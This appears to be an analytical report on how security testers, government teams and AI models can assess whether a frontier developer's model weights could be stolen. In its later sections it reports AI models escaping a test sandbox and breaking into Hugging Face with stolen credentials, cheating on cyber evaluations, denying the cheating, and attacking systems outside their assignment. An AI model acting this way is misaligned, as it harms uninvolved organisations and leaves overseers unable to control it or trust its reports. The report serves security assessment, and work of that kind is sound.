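RAND counts eight attack vectors that are likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. Its table of scores shows nine, perhaps because the count in the text leaves out military takeover, which becomes feasible only at OC5. The last column of the table below is a rough judgement of what testers could do.

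| Attack | Chance of success at OC4 | Chance of success at OC5 | Could testers try it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden backdoors in security products | 20–40% | 20–40% | No |
| Model extraction | 20–40% | 40–60% | In a separate test |
| Reading signals that equipment gives off | 20–40% | 40–60% | In a laboratory |
| Defeating electronic locks, cameras and alarms | 40–60% | Over 80% | Often |
| Opening tamper-resistant hardware | 20–40% | 40–60% | In a laboratory |
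| Armed break-in | 20–40% | 60–80% | No |
| Military takeover | Up to 20% | 20–40% | No |
| Placing a candidate in a job | 40–60% | Over 80% | Rarely |
| Pressure on the whole organisation, for example through an investor | 40–60% | Over 80% | No |

"Infeasible" is a strong word for a score that allows up to a 20 percent chance. The scores also reflect whether an attacker would be willing to use a method, so a low score does not prove that criminals lack the ability. RAND's example of an armed break-in took place at a Chicago data centre, where intruders incapacitated a guard and stole server equipment. It was the fourth break-in there in two years, and ordinary thieves seem the most likely culprits.

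Even so, a developer that claims only to resist criminals can reasonably leave most of these attacks out of an exercise, but one that claims SL4 or SL5 can't unless it has other evidence about them. RAND describes an OC4 operation as roughly 100 experienced people working for a year with up to $10 million, and an OC5 operation as 1,000 people working for years with up to $1 billion. A developer is unlikely to pay for an exercise on the OC5 scale, even if the law allowed it.

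### Granted access as a remedy

Testers are not allowed to bribe an employee, but the developer can give them an employee's login and let them continue as if they had. Similarly, the developer can give testers the kind of account a maintenance contractor uses instead of having them attack the contractor. Granting access in this way is the main remedy for exclusions. It doesn't test whether the excluded step would work, but it lets the testers examine everything that comes after it.

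For exercises at OC5, *AI Security Priorities* proposes that testers start with much more than this. It wants a future standard to define four kinds of elevated capability, informed by realistic intelligence about what such attackers can do:

- **Insider credentials** stand in for an employee whom the attacker has recruited, coerced or placed in the company.
- **Network access** simulates the use of a flaw that nobody else knows about.
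- **Physical access** to the developer's facilities takes the place of a break-in or a corrupt guard.
- **Full knowledge of the system** replaces the months or years that a state could spend studying it.

The proposal makes sense because it concentrates the testers' limited time on defences that should hold after the outer ones have failed. It also partly makes up for the shortage of testers with OC5 skills. Alongside grants, *AI Security Priorities* would still have the testers use aggressive tactics: malware, deception of staff, tests of physical security, and real or simulated human intelligence operations.

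Each substitute has limits. A login is less useful than a cooperative employee, who can also answer a colleague's suspicious question, explain an undocumented system or wait six months for a better opportunity. RAND's SL3 measures require at least two people to approve changes to sensitive software. This might stop testers with one login, but an intelligence agency might recruit a second employee. RAND notes that recruiters can lie about who they are and what they want, so an employee who thinks the company is too secretive might believe they are helping a campaign for openness.

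Granting testers a single network position likewise simulates a single unknown flaw, but an OC5 attacker may have another flaw ready for each later barrier. To imitate this, the control team would have to grant access past each barrier in turn and record how well the remaining ones resisted attack. RAND's rule that testers should attack each security layer independently has much the same effect.

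### What a success after granted access shows

If the developer gives testers an employee's credentials and they reach the weights, they have not shown that an outsider could get those credentials. A headline such as "testers reached the weights in nine days" would be misleading because it omits this starting access.

When testers start with an employee's credentials, the developer should include that condition in the reported result, for example "given an employee's credentials, the team reached the weights in nine days". This claim is narrower but still useful, because the board can learn from it that the weights are only as safe as the credentials. The result also counts as a failure under RAND's standard for SL3, which requires each layer to hold even if the other has failed.

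Someone who wants the overall chance of theft has to estimate the granted step separately. Suppose a theft has three steps:

1. The attacker obtains an employee's credentials. The exercise skipped this step.
2. The attacker uses them to read the decrypted weights. The testers did this, and the security chief puts a real attacker's chance at 80 percent.
3. The attacker copies the weights out before anyone intervenes. The testers managed it with a dummy file, but the defenders nearly caught them, so the security chief says 50 percent.

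Each chance is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded, so the overall chance is the three multiplied together. The last two multiply to 40 percent (0.8 × 0.5), so the overall chance is 40 percent of the first.

| Chance of obtaining the credentials | Overall chance of theft |
|---|---|
| 5% | 2% |
| 20% | 8% |
| 60% | 24% |
| 80% | 32% |

The security chief could also be wrong about the tested steps. If the chance of obtaining the credentials is 20 percent, and the chance of success is really between 70 and 90 percent for the second step and between 40 and 60 percent for the third, the total runs from about 6 to 11 percent. That range spans a factor of two, while the range for the granted step changes the total by a factor of 16. Weeks of expensive testing have narrowed the estimates for the second and third steps, but the total still depends mostly on the chance of obtaining the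 credentials.

A range as wide as 5 to 80 percent is reasonable. RAND's score for bribery by an OC3 attacker corresponds to 60 to 80 percent for an average technology company, but a developer with a good insider-threat programme might justify a much lower figure. The estimate should also allow for repeated attempts. If each approach to an employee has a 5 percent chance of success, ten independent approaches have a 40 percent chance of at least one success, which would raise the overall chance of theft from 2 percent to 16 percent. Real approaches are not independent, because one employee who reports a bribe can alert the others.

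The objection is also stronger for some credentials than for others. Giving testers an ordinary employee's login is a fairly small concession. In CISA's two exercises at infrastructure organisations, 3 of the 20 employees who received the testers' initial emails fell for them. At that rate, an attacker who emailed 20 people would have about a 96 percent chance of deceiving at least one, though security measures may still block what follows, as they did in one of those exercises.

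A login with special rights over the weights gives testers a much larger head start than an ordinary login does. At SL3, RAND would let no more than 20 people copy the weights. An attacker would have to identify and then deceive or recruit one of them, so the red-team report should state whose credentials the testers received.

### How a narrow scope can produce a good result

*AI Security Priorities* finds that organisations frequently restrict what testers may attack, and warns that this can give the organisations a false sense of security. Some impose restrictions for the reasons already described. Others may want a good result, particularly if a bad one would delay a product.

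A developer can make it less likely that testers reach the weights by restricting the exercise. It could limit the exercise to the live service and leave out the research machines, where more people work with the weights and the controls may be looser. It could forbid deceptive emails because the last ones upset staff, or exclude a system on the grounds that it will soon be replaced. It could also refuse to give the testers initial access, so that they spend all their time trying to get in. Even with these restrictions, it would still be true to write in the summary that an independent team attacked the company for 12 weeks and did not reach the weights.

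According to *AI Security Priorities*, vague standards let companies impose unrealistic limits on testers and still claim to comply. Detailed standards would make this harder, but the paper acknowledges that some companies might reject overly rigid ones.

Until there is a standard, anyone relying on a result should ask to see:

- A list of every place that holds the weights, with those outside the scope marked. RAND names five environments to check: training, research, internal use, the public service, and copies that other organisations run on their own premises.
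- Every exclusion, with the reason for it, who asked for it and when. One that the developer added halfway through the attack deserves particular attention.
- All granted access, what it stood in for and when the testers received it.
- Any request the testers made that the developer refused. RAND's SL3 standard gives the team whatever access or information it needs to test another part of the system, so a refusal needs a good explanation.
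- Other evidence about each excluded category, such as a supplier's test results or a review of the insider-threat programme.

A company could fairly object to publishing all this, since a list of untested systems would help a thief. *AI Security Priorities* argues that confidentiality should not limit the scope of an assessment, and suggests security-cleared assessors, different levels of disclosure for different readers, and strict data-handling rules. An assessor could see the full list, while the public version could give only which of the nine categories the exercise covered, what access the testers received, and whether the developer refused any of their requests.

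## How good the testers were

The federal agency that CISA tested in 2023 was much better at catching its own red teams than at catching CISA's. An exercise's result depends partly on who the testers are, so interpreting it requires knowing what they were capable of.

Sella Nevo, whose group at RAND wrote its report on weight security, argues in an interview that testers must be a reasonable imitation of the attacker the developer wants to stop (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*). He says they need talent, plenty of time, money and tools, and a mix of skills that includes getting into buildings and deceiving people. His extreme example of an inadequate test is a company that lets someone attack it for 30 minutes and then considers itself safe from Russia for five years.

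Few teams have all these skills. Banerjee and Aarne write that conventional red teams are good at breaking into networks but usually know little about attacking machine learning, while machine-learning specialists may lack the methods of a state's operatives. They suggest giving the two groups separate exercises. Separate exercises could miss a route to the weights that needs both skills, such as using a flaw in the software that runs a model to reach the storage system behind it. Nevo considers machine-learning software unusually insecure, partly because companies build it in a hurry. According to its documentation, some of this software is not meant for secure environments.

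### A commercial team and a state operation

The table compares the four-person team from the earlier calculations with RAND's descriptions of state operations. It assumes 250 working days a year and, for OC5, two years of work. The last three rows are rough judgements.

| | Commercial team | OC4 operation | OC5 operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 4 | About 100 | About 1,000 |
| Time | 12 weeks | About a year | Several years |
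| Labour | 240 person-days | About 25,000 person-days | At least 500,000 person-days |
| Undisclosed software flaws | Any it already has or finds during the test | A private stock | A large stock that it can replenish |
| Spies | None | Some | Many, perhaps already in place |
| After being caught | The test ends or continues by agreement | Can try again | Can try again |

The commercial team does about 1 percent of the work of an OC4 operation and less than 0.05 percent of the work of an OC5 operation. States have enough people to run operations this large. RAND cites a press report that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, and a remark by an FBI director implying that China has more than 175,000 hackers. If 0.1 percent of those hackers worked on one AI developer, they would outnumber the staff of an OC4 operation.

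A state's stock of undisclosed software flaws may matter more than its headcount. Nevo guesses that China has dozens or hundreds, because of its law on reporting flaws. He adds that a capable attacker can get a steady supply of new ones by breaking into the channels researchers use to report flaws to software makers. Testers who once worked for an intelligence agency may bring its skills but not its stock of flaws. The size of this advantage is uncertain, since RAND's experts disagreed especially strongly about how feasible it is to get access to such flaws on a large scale.

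A state can recruit insiders, which gives it many more chances to steal the weights than testers have. Nevo doubts that any chief executive has 50 employees they could be 98 percent sure wouldn't steal the weights. Even if 50 such employees could each copy the weights and acted independently, the chance that at least one would leak them is about 64 percent (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). A state can approach all 50 over several years, while testers are not allowed to bribe or threaten any of them.

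States can also be more patient. In an operation that began in 2019, attackers thought to work for Russia's foreign intelligence service hid a backdoor in updates from the software company SolarWinds. About 18,000 organisations installed it, and the attackers chose more than 200 of them for further intrusion. The backdoor waited about two weeks before contacting its operators, who controlled every intrusion by hand. Nevo estimates that the attackers had undetected access for about 14 months, five times as long as a 12-week test.

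Being caught also has different consequences for a state. It may lose a valuable tool and face diplomatic protests, but the victim's police usually can't reach its operatives. If the defenders remove them, they can come back next year with a different method.

### The gap at OC5

According to *AI Security Priorities*, developers can generally buy red-teaming that imitates OC3 attackers and some OC4 attackers, often at a high price, but no commercial service can fully imitate an OC5 attacker.

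Some of the people making this judgement profit from the market they describe. Three of the authors work for Irregular, a red-teaming company, and two of them co-founded it and own shares in it. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and workshop that the paper's rankings are based on.

RAND's review process was meant to offset this. The reviewers had no financial interest in the organisations that the recommendations could affect, and they read the full disclosure before they started. Besides checking the evidence, they had to assess whether the interviews, workshop or scoring could have favoured the authors with conflicts. This is a serious check, but four of the other authors work at RAND, and reviewers can't change the questions that interviewers have already asked. Sella Nevo is also a senior author of the paper, so his interview is not an independent second opinion.

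The claim about OC5 is easier to believe. RAND's figures for staff and money support it, and a company that sells tests gains little by admitting that they fall short, unless it hopes to sell a better version later. The claim about OC3 and OC4 warrants more caution because it makes the existing service look good and is based on expert judgement rather than trials.

Nevo suggests a cheap way to imitate a state's stock of exploitable flaws. The developer gives the testers a few cards, each of which lets them declare that they have overcome a system that is blocking them. The developer could then report how many cards they needed. If one developer's testers reach the weights without using a card and another's need three, the second developer is probably better defended, provided the teams are equally good.

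Nevo also warns that the developer can't dismiss a successful attack by saying that a real attacker would have no cards, since the cards stand for things a capable attacker does have. This reasoning is fair only if the number of cards is realistic. Someone who knows what states can do has to choose that number, and most people with that knowledge work for governments.

### Planted weaknesses and track records

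So far, the security chief has had to assume a figure for test power, the chance that an exercise would have reached the weights if the attacker of concern could. A developer can gather some evidence for that figure.

The control team can plant weaknesses before the test and count how many the testers find. Software engineers call this error seeding and use it to judge how thoroughly someone has checked a program. If the testers find 6 of 10 planted weaknesses, the best estimate is that they would find 60 percent of similar ones, but with such a small sample the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 26 to 88 percent.

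A team that finds most weaknesses can still have low test power. Suppose the only route to the weights depends on three weaknesses, and the testers have an independent 60 percent chance of finding each one. Their chance of completing the route is 0.6³, or about 22 percent. With five separate such routes, they would have about a 70 percent chance of completing at least one.

Test power therefore falls as a developer closes routes, even if the testers are just as skilled. A team that easily broke into a badly defended company may have little chance of finding the last open route into a well-defended one. The developer needs a new estimate of test power after every major security improvement.

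A real intruder could use a planted flaw, so the control team has to watch it closely and remove it afterwards, or plant it in a replica of the system instead. Planted flaws are also only as hard to find as their designers can make them. Staff can recreate an old configuration error, but they can't plant a type of flaw that nobody has discovered yet. The results are therefore useful for estimating power against criminals but much less useful for OC5.

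A team's track record is easier to obtain. Suppose a team reached its objective in 8 of its last 10 exercises. Its chance of finding an open route into those targets, where one existed, was probably at least 80 percent, because the other two may have had none. But the targets may have been much weaker than an AI developer, and the testing company chooses which results to advertise. The people responsible for the successes may also have left, so a developer should ask about the individuals it is hiring as well as the company.

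The team's misses would be more informative. A developer could ask how often another team, a bug hunter or a real attacker later found a serious weakness in a system these testers had examined. The answer would leave out weaknesses that nobody has found yet, but a testing company that has never checked can't know how much it overlooks.

### Two teams on one target

A developer can send two independent teams against the same systems and use the overlap in their findings to estimate how many weaknesses remain undiscovered. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch and see what share is marked.

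Suppose the first team finds 12 weaknesses and the second finds 10, with 4 in common. The first team found 4 of the second team's 10, or 40 percent. If it also found 40 percent of all the weaknesses, there are about 30 in total:

12 × 10 ÷ 4 = 30

Together the teams found 18 different weaknesses (12 + 10 − 4) out of an estimated 30, which leaves about 12 that neither found. The estimate is rough because it depends heavily on the overlap. The estimated total would be 40 with three findings in common and 24 with five.

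The estimate of 30 is probably too low, because the formula assumes that a weakness found by one team is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. Teams often use the same tools, train on the same material and start with the same well-known techniques, so they tend to find the same easy weaknesses and miss the same hard ones. This increases the overlap and lowers the estimate.

The error can be large. Suppose a system has 60 weaknesses, 20 easy to find and 40 hard to find. Each team has a 50 percent chance of finding each easy one and a 5 percent chance of finding each hard one. On average, each team finds 12 (10 easy and 2 hard), and the two teams have about 5 in common. The formula then gives about 28, less than half the true number. The missing weaknesses are nearly all hard ones, which a state is better able to find than the testers are.

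The teams should therefore differ as much as possible in background and methods. The second team has to finish before the developer repairs what the first team found, or there will be no overlap to count. If the teams divide the systems between them, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high.

A similar comparison can measure test power directly if both teams attack several developers. Suppose team B reaches the weights at five developers, and team A, working separately, reaches them at three of those five. Team A's power is about 60 percent for the routes that team B can find. Five cases are too few for a precise figure, and a single developer could not provide even that many. *AI Security Priorities* calls for research on whether different assessors reach consistent results, and such research could supply the data.

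### Who picks and pays the testers

A developer's own testers know its systems and can work on them all year. But their managers may not welcome bad news, and the testers may share the defenders' assumptions about where an attack will come from. Defenders also get used to the testers' methods, as CISA's exercise at the federal agency showed. In-house testing is good for finding things to fix, but Nevo argues that a company needs a third-party team if it wants the government or the public to rely on the result.

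Outside testers have a different problem. The developer chooses and pays them, and may not rehire a team that embarrasses it. As one remedy, *AI Security Priorities* suggests a list of elite teams that have met set criteria in advance. The list would help more if someone other than the developer picked from it. The paper also suggests that auditors should not advise the companies they assess, and cites the US law that restricts the consulting work financial auditors can do for their audit clients. Under a similar rule for red-teaming, a company that had designed a developer's defences could not also test them.

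Rotating the testers limits how close they get to the client and brings in new methods. But a new team may spend weeks learning what the old one already knew, and a change in the result could then reflect the change of team rather than the defences. A developer that reports the result every year could have the outgoing and incoming teams both test the same systems once. This would show how far their results differ and provide the data for a two-team estimate.

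Testers paid a flat fee earn the same whether they reach the weights or give up early. Nevo thinks pay should depend partly on success, which he says is not usual. A bonus for success would also make a failure to reach the weights more convincing as evidence of security, because a team offered a large bonus probably tried hard to earn it.

The terms of the testers' bonus affect how they work. Nevo has heard organisations say that testers always get in but that the defenders always detect them. If testers are judged only on getting in, they have little reason to hide, so detecting them is poor evidence that the defenders would catch a thief. Paying for each finding encourages testers to report many trivial weaknesses instead of spending a month on a difficult one. For weight theft, the largest payment should probably go to testers who copy out a dummy file undetected. That would give testers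 a reason to press for generous access, so the control team should decide what access to grant before it sets the bonus.

### The case for government teams

If no commercial team can fully imitate a leading intelligence agency, such an agency could do the testing itself. *AI Security Priorities* argues that government teams could provide better assessments than commercial ones because they could draw on concrete intelligence about attackers. It adds that continuous testing may be more useful than occasional exercises, and cites US nuclear regulation, under which at least two government inspectors work full time at each reactor site.

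There is political pressure for more government help. *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology.

In Banerjee and Aarne's more detailed plan, teams from the US intelligence agencies would try to break into AI companies' training data, computing clusters and development systems, while private specialists would separately try to corrupt models. The programme would start with one or two volunteer companies and add two or three more in its second year. By the third year, it could become compulsory for frontier developers that hold large federal contracts or that the government designates as critical infrastructure.

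The plan mainly covers tampering with models, but it would need only modest changes to cover theft. An intruder who controls a training cluster is already close to the weights. The exercise would also have to test whether the intruder could read the weights and copy them out, which someone who only wants to corrupt the training data doesn't need to do.

Banerjee and Aarne cite Eligible Receiver 97 as a precedent and credit it with starting the changes that eventually led to US Cyber Command. It is a good precedent for getting leaders to act but a weaker one for imitating OC5, because the NSA's team was limited to commercially available tools. An agency today might also refuse to use the flaws it keeps secret on a company that would then repair them. Government testers might still need cards or granted access to stand in for those flaws, though they would have a better idea of how many cards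 to allow.

### Objections to government teams

Banerjee and Aarne want the results classified so that they don't guide attackers, with only anonymised lessons shared among the participating companies. This is sensible for security, but it would make the results useless to investors, customers and the public. Even the developer's own directors might need clearances to see them. The government could publish a short statement of which class of attacker the team imitated and which milestone the team reached, but might consider even that too revealing.

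There are also conflicts of interest. An agency that breaks into foreign networks may prefer to keep a flaw secret rather than tell the developer about it. According to Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a June 2026 executive order lets the NSA's director decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer might hesitate to reveal its weaknesses in detail to an agency with that power. Horizon notes that OpenAI and others have argued for a civilian agency to evaluate models, and companies could make the same argument about tests of their networks.

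Civilian agencies may not have the staff. CISA, the most obvious candidate, had lost about a third of its workforce in the year before Horizon's guide and was on its third acting director. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes the NSA as the only federal agency capable of red-teaming the top models. Red-teaming models is a different task, but it would probably compete for some of the same people.

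Companies may also be reluctant for commercial reasons. Foreign customers might not like a US intelligence agency having access to systems that hold their data, and a developer could lose a federal contract after a bad result. A voluntary programme might therefore attract the developers most confident in their defences, and its results would make the industry look safer than it is. Compulsory tests would remove this bias but give companies more reason to argue over the tests' scope.

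### What exists in late 2026

The US government took a step towards such a programme in June 2026, when the White House issued a national security memorandum, NSPM-11. Crowell reports in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* that the memorandum gave the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" companies, including joint red-team exercises. The NSA's director, acting through the agency's AI Security Center, is one of the officials responsible, according to Small Wars Journal (2026).

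The 120 days ended around the start of October. As of early December, neither the government nor any AI developer appears to have announced an exercise against a developer's own network. A joint exercise could also be much gentler than the surprise attack that Banerjee and Aarne propose, because the company would help run it.

The publicly known government programmes test the models themselves. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI covering pre-release evaluations (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). The NSA has a leading role in a newer voluntary programme, but its deputy director would not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026). These evaluations can establish how dangerous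 a stolen model would be, but they don't test how hard the model would be to steal.

The lack of an announcement is only weak evidence that no exercise took place. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that its discussions with developers about AI and encryption stayed secret for months. But VandeHei also writes that the developers secure and police themselves, which suggests that government attacks on their networks are at least not routine.

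## AI systems as testers and as attackers

Governments test the newest models partly because those models can now attack computer networks without human help. A developer can use that ability to test its own defences continuously, and a thief can use it to try to steal the weights. Evaluations of a model's dangerous abilities therefore also provide evidence about the AI testers a developer could use and the AI attackers it will face.

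### The UK's simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute measures this ability with *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks. A model receives a goal and has to plan and carry out the whole attack alone. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, according to the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

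Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete this range, The Last Ones, in April 2026. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint of the model completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, a range no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the 95 percent confidence intervals for the success rates on The Last Ones run from 26 to 88 percent for the Mythos Preview checkpoint and from 7 to 65 percent for GPT-5.5, so it isn't certain which model is better.

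Some news reports give lower counts because they describe earlier tests. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* notes that the previous checkpoint of Mythos Preview managed only 3 in 10. Anyone who uses a model as a tester should record its exact version as well as its name.

Both ranges are easier to attack than a real company's network. Their designers planted weaknesses that form a route to the goal, and the model starts with access to the network. The ranges have no defenders or defensive software, and the model faces no penalty for setting off an alarm.

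The institute's hardest range, Zero Energy, removes some of these advantages. It imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research, so it resembles an AI developer more closely than the other two ranges do. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes separate corporate, management and research zones, protected by security software and other standard measures. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The range had no planted attack route, so the models had to find one themselves.

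The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the number of runs, and Zorz gives the median times and costs.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
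| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute had spent five months designing, building and securing the range. Thesis9 points out that the five months are not how long a human would need to break into it.

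Twelve successes in twelve runs imply, at 95 percent confidence, that the chance of success per run is at least 78 percent. But every run attacked the same network, so the figure is weak evidence of how often the model would succeed on other networks.

### What Zero Energy leaves out

The newest range still has no active defenders. Its security software ran automatically, and no person or AI system responded to its alerts. A median run of 15 hours might give a good security team time to intervene, but it would not help an organisation like the federal agency in CISA's exercise, whose defenders failed to uncover the intruders in five months.

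Other features also made the range easier. Zorz reports that one Windows credential protection was off for technical reasons and that the software lacked the latest patches. A configuration error also gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute intended, so they effectively started with a foothold inside, though without login credentials. The institute plans to test outside and inside starting positions separately in the next version.

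Some of the conditions held the models back. The models had no internet access, no employees to deceive, and no one to guide them when they got stuck. The institute describes the result as a lower bound on what the models can do.

It also switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse to help with hacking. The results therefore overstate what an ordinary customer could do with the models, but someone who had stolen the weights would realistically be working without those safeguards.

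The goal in Zero Energy was administrator control of the research zone, well short of copying out weights. In two of CISA's three exercises, control of the main Windows network was not enough to reach every sensitive system. The models' success makes it more likely that an AI attacker could gain administrator control at a developer, but Zero Energy did not test the later milestones.

### OpenAI's "Critical" rating and Irregular's tests

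In September 2026, OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for managing severe risks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions, either of which is enough:

- The model can find previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened, critical real-world systems and build working attacks on them, without human intervention.
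- The model can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

The red-teaming company Irregular tested the same model with OpenAI's cooperation and saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The two findings come from different tests, so they do not necessarily contradict each other.

OpenAI's experts examined the model's attacks on a hardened browser and operating system. The model had found unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks, including one that escaped the browser's *sandbox*, the barrier meant to contain malicious code. It also scored 100 percent on a public benchmark of attacks on known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a newer set of 20 recent flaws. While working on those, the model found and used two other flaws that nobody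 had reported.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a broader set of tasks. The model solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It solved 63 percent of the easy challenges, 30 percent of the medium ones and 39 percent of the hard ones, but none of the "Elite" ones. In a separate test of multi-stage attacks, its average success rate was 59 percent, compared with 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

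Irregular also found a browser flaw with the model's help, but it had turned off the sandbox for that test, so the attack alone would not have taken over an ordinary computer. OpenAI's attack did get past the sandbox. A model can therefore defeat some hardened software and still fail against the best-defended targets. Neither company defines "hardened" precisely, so they may be using the word differently.

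OpenAI was judging its own product, but had little reason to exaggerate. It delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened safeguards. According to the AI Security Institute, the later Zero Energy runs support OpenAI's rating on the second condition. However, the missing protections and the configuration error weaken that support.

For weight theft, Irregular's results on evasion may matter most. GPT-6 Astra was much better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol at breaking in but hardly better at avoiding detection, succeeding at 52 percent of the evasion tasks compared with Sol's 51 percent. If the same is true in a real network, good monitoring and a quick response could still stop an attacker who gets past other defences. But these tasks were short and separate, so they don't establish whether a security team would notice a model during a full attack.

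### The Hugging Face breach as an unplanned exercise

In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked a real organisation during a test. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* reports that OpenAI had asked GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model to solve a hacking challenge, with their safeguards reduced. The models broke out of the closed test environment and looked for the answers at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They used stolen credentials and further vulnerabilities to get into part of the company's production infrastructure.

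The breach happened under conditions that a control team would struggle to arrange in an exercise. The defenders had no warning, because nobody had planned the attack. The models started outside Hugging Face, without access from the company, and ignored the limits of their assignment. They were looking for test answers rather than weights. The breach reached the weight-theft milestone of first entry and possibly others, but Axios doesn't report that the models read or copied anyone's private weights.

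The defenders' performance is harder to score because Axios does not say what first raised the alarm or how long the models had been inside. A developer would need both facts to judge whether the defenders could have stopped a theft. Hugging Face was already dealing with an AI-led attack when OpenAI identified its own models as the attackers the following week. Hugging Face investigated with GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, after the safeguards on leading US models hindered its work.

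The breach weakens the objection that success in a simulation may not carry over to real networks. Hugging Face had real users and live systems, and the models broke in. But it is only one case, and similar attempts that failed would have attracted much less attention.

The breach is also evidence about OpenAI's controls on what leaves its systems. The models escaped an environment meant to contain them, in effect running an unauthorised version of RAND's SL4 escape test. A test environment may have looser controls than weight storage, so this doesn't prove that the weights could have left by the same route. But OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks to improve isolation, network controls and monitoring. Training systems have to handle weights, so OpenAI evidently thought the lessons applied beyond one test.

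Models from other developers also reached real systems that summer. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) lists Google, Anthropic and Meta alongside OpenAI, and reports that most of the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. Human testers have exploited the same kind of weakness since 1997.

### Testing every day

A developer could use these models as testers far more often than it could hire people. Under the earlier calculation, a developer needs 59 clean tests in a row to show, at 95 percent confidence, that the testers' chance of success is no more than 5 percent. At one test every three years, that would take 174 years. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, 59 runs would cost about $9,900 in model usage. Staff to supervise the runs and a realistic copy of the network would cost more.

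The developer could repeat the test after every significant change to its network and compare results from week to week without wondering whether a different team explained the difference. It could also plant weaknesses in a replica and count how often the model found them, which would give a much larger sample for estimating test power. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* gives a small example from July 2026, when its engineers used frontier models to look for configuration errors in the institute's own research platform.

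A large sample is only as good as the tester, as the Zero Energy results show. Suppose a developer with a similar network had run GPT-5.6 Sol against it 59 times without a successful attack. The 5 percent bound would be correct for that model, used in that way. But GPT-6 Astra would still have found a route in every run, so the test power for an attacker using it would have been close to zero. The institute notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, tokens or different prompts, which is another reason not to treat its failures as proof of a strong defence.

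Using several models would help. XBOW, a company that sells AI-driven security testing, recommends a "cadre of models" instead of one, according to The Decoder. Two models from different developers could also replace the two teams in an overlap estimate. The estimate would probably still be too low, because both models were trained on much of the same public material.

In XBOW's tests of Mythos Preview, taking away the running system hurt the model's performance more than taking away the source code, even when the flaw was entirely in the code. A developer that gives an AI tester only its code could therefore get a falsely reassuring result.

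AI testers create problems that human testers mostly do not:

- **They may leave the agreed scope.** The AI Security Institute found that every model it examined sometimes cheated in cyber evaluations. Axios gives rates of 12.6 percent of runs for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8 percent for Mythos Preview.
- **Their reports may be false.** Models often did not admit to cheating when the institute asked them about it. A marker file is a better check on success than the model's own account.
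- **They may refuse to attack.** A model with its safeguards on could produce a clean result by declining to try. Someone has to read the logs before counting that as evidence of security.

It is unclear whether newer models stay within scope more reliably. OpenAI tested whether models would attack surrounding systems instead of doing a hard assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56 percent of tests, and GPT-6 Astra in none. But the AI Security Institute found in its own simulations that GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks through software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models. During one of the institute's routine evaluations, AI agents acted against real people and organisations. A developer should therefore start with an isolated replica and use an AI tester on live systems only under close supervision.

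AI testers do not replace human teams, because a model working through the network cannot follow an employee into the building or test whether a guard would notice. Continuous automated tests are best at finding digital attack routes that open between the larger exercises, and they leave human specialists more time for other work.

### Weaker attackers with better tools

Criminals can use AI too, and they don't need the best model. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that models anyone can download trail the leading closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. The AI Security Institute had put the gap at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

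If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind the leading models, criminals could have one as capable as GPT-6 Astra by about March or April 2027. That date is a projection from past models, and the institute cautions that its measurements don't predict whether open-weight developers will match the most recent jumps in ability. A theft could also close the gap immediately, since the thief would have the leading model.

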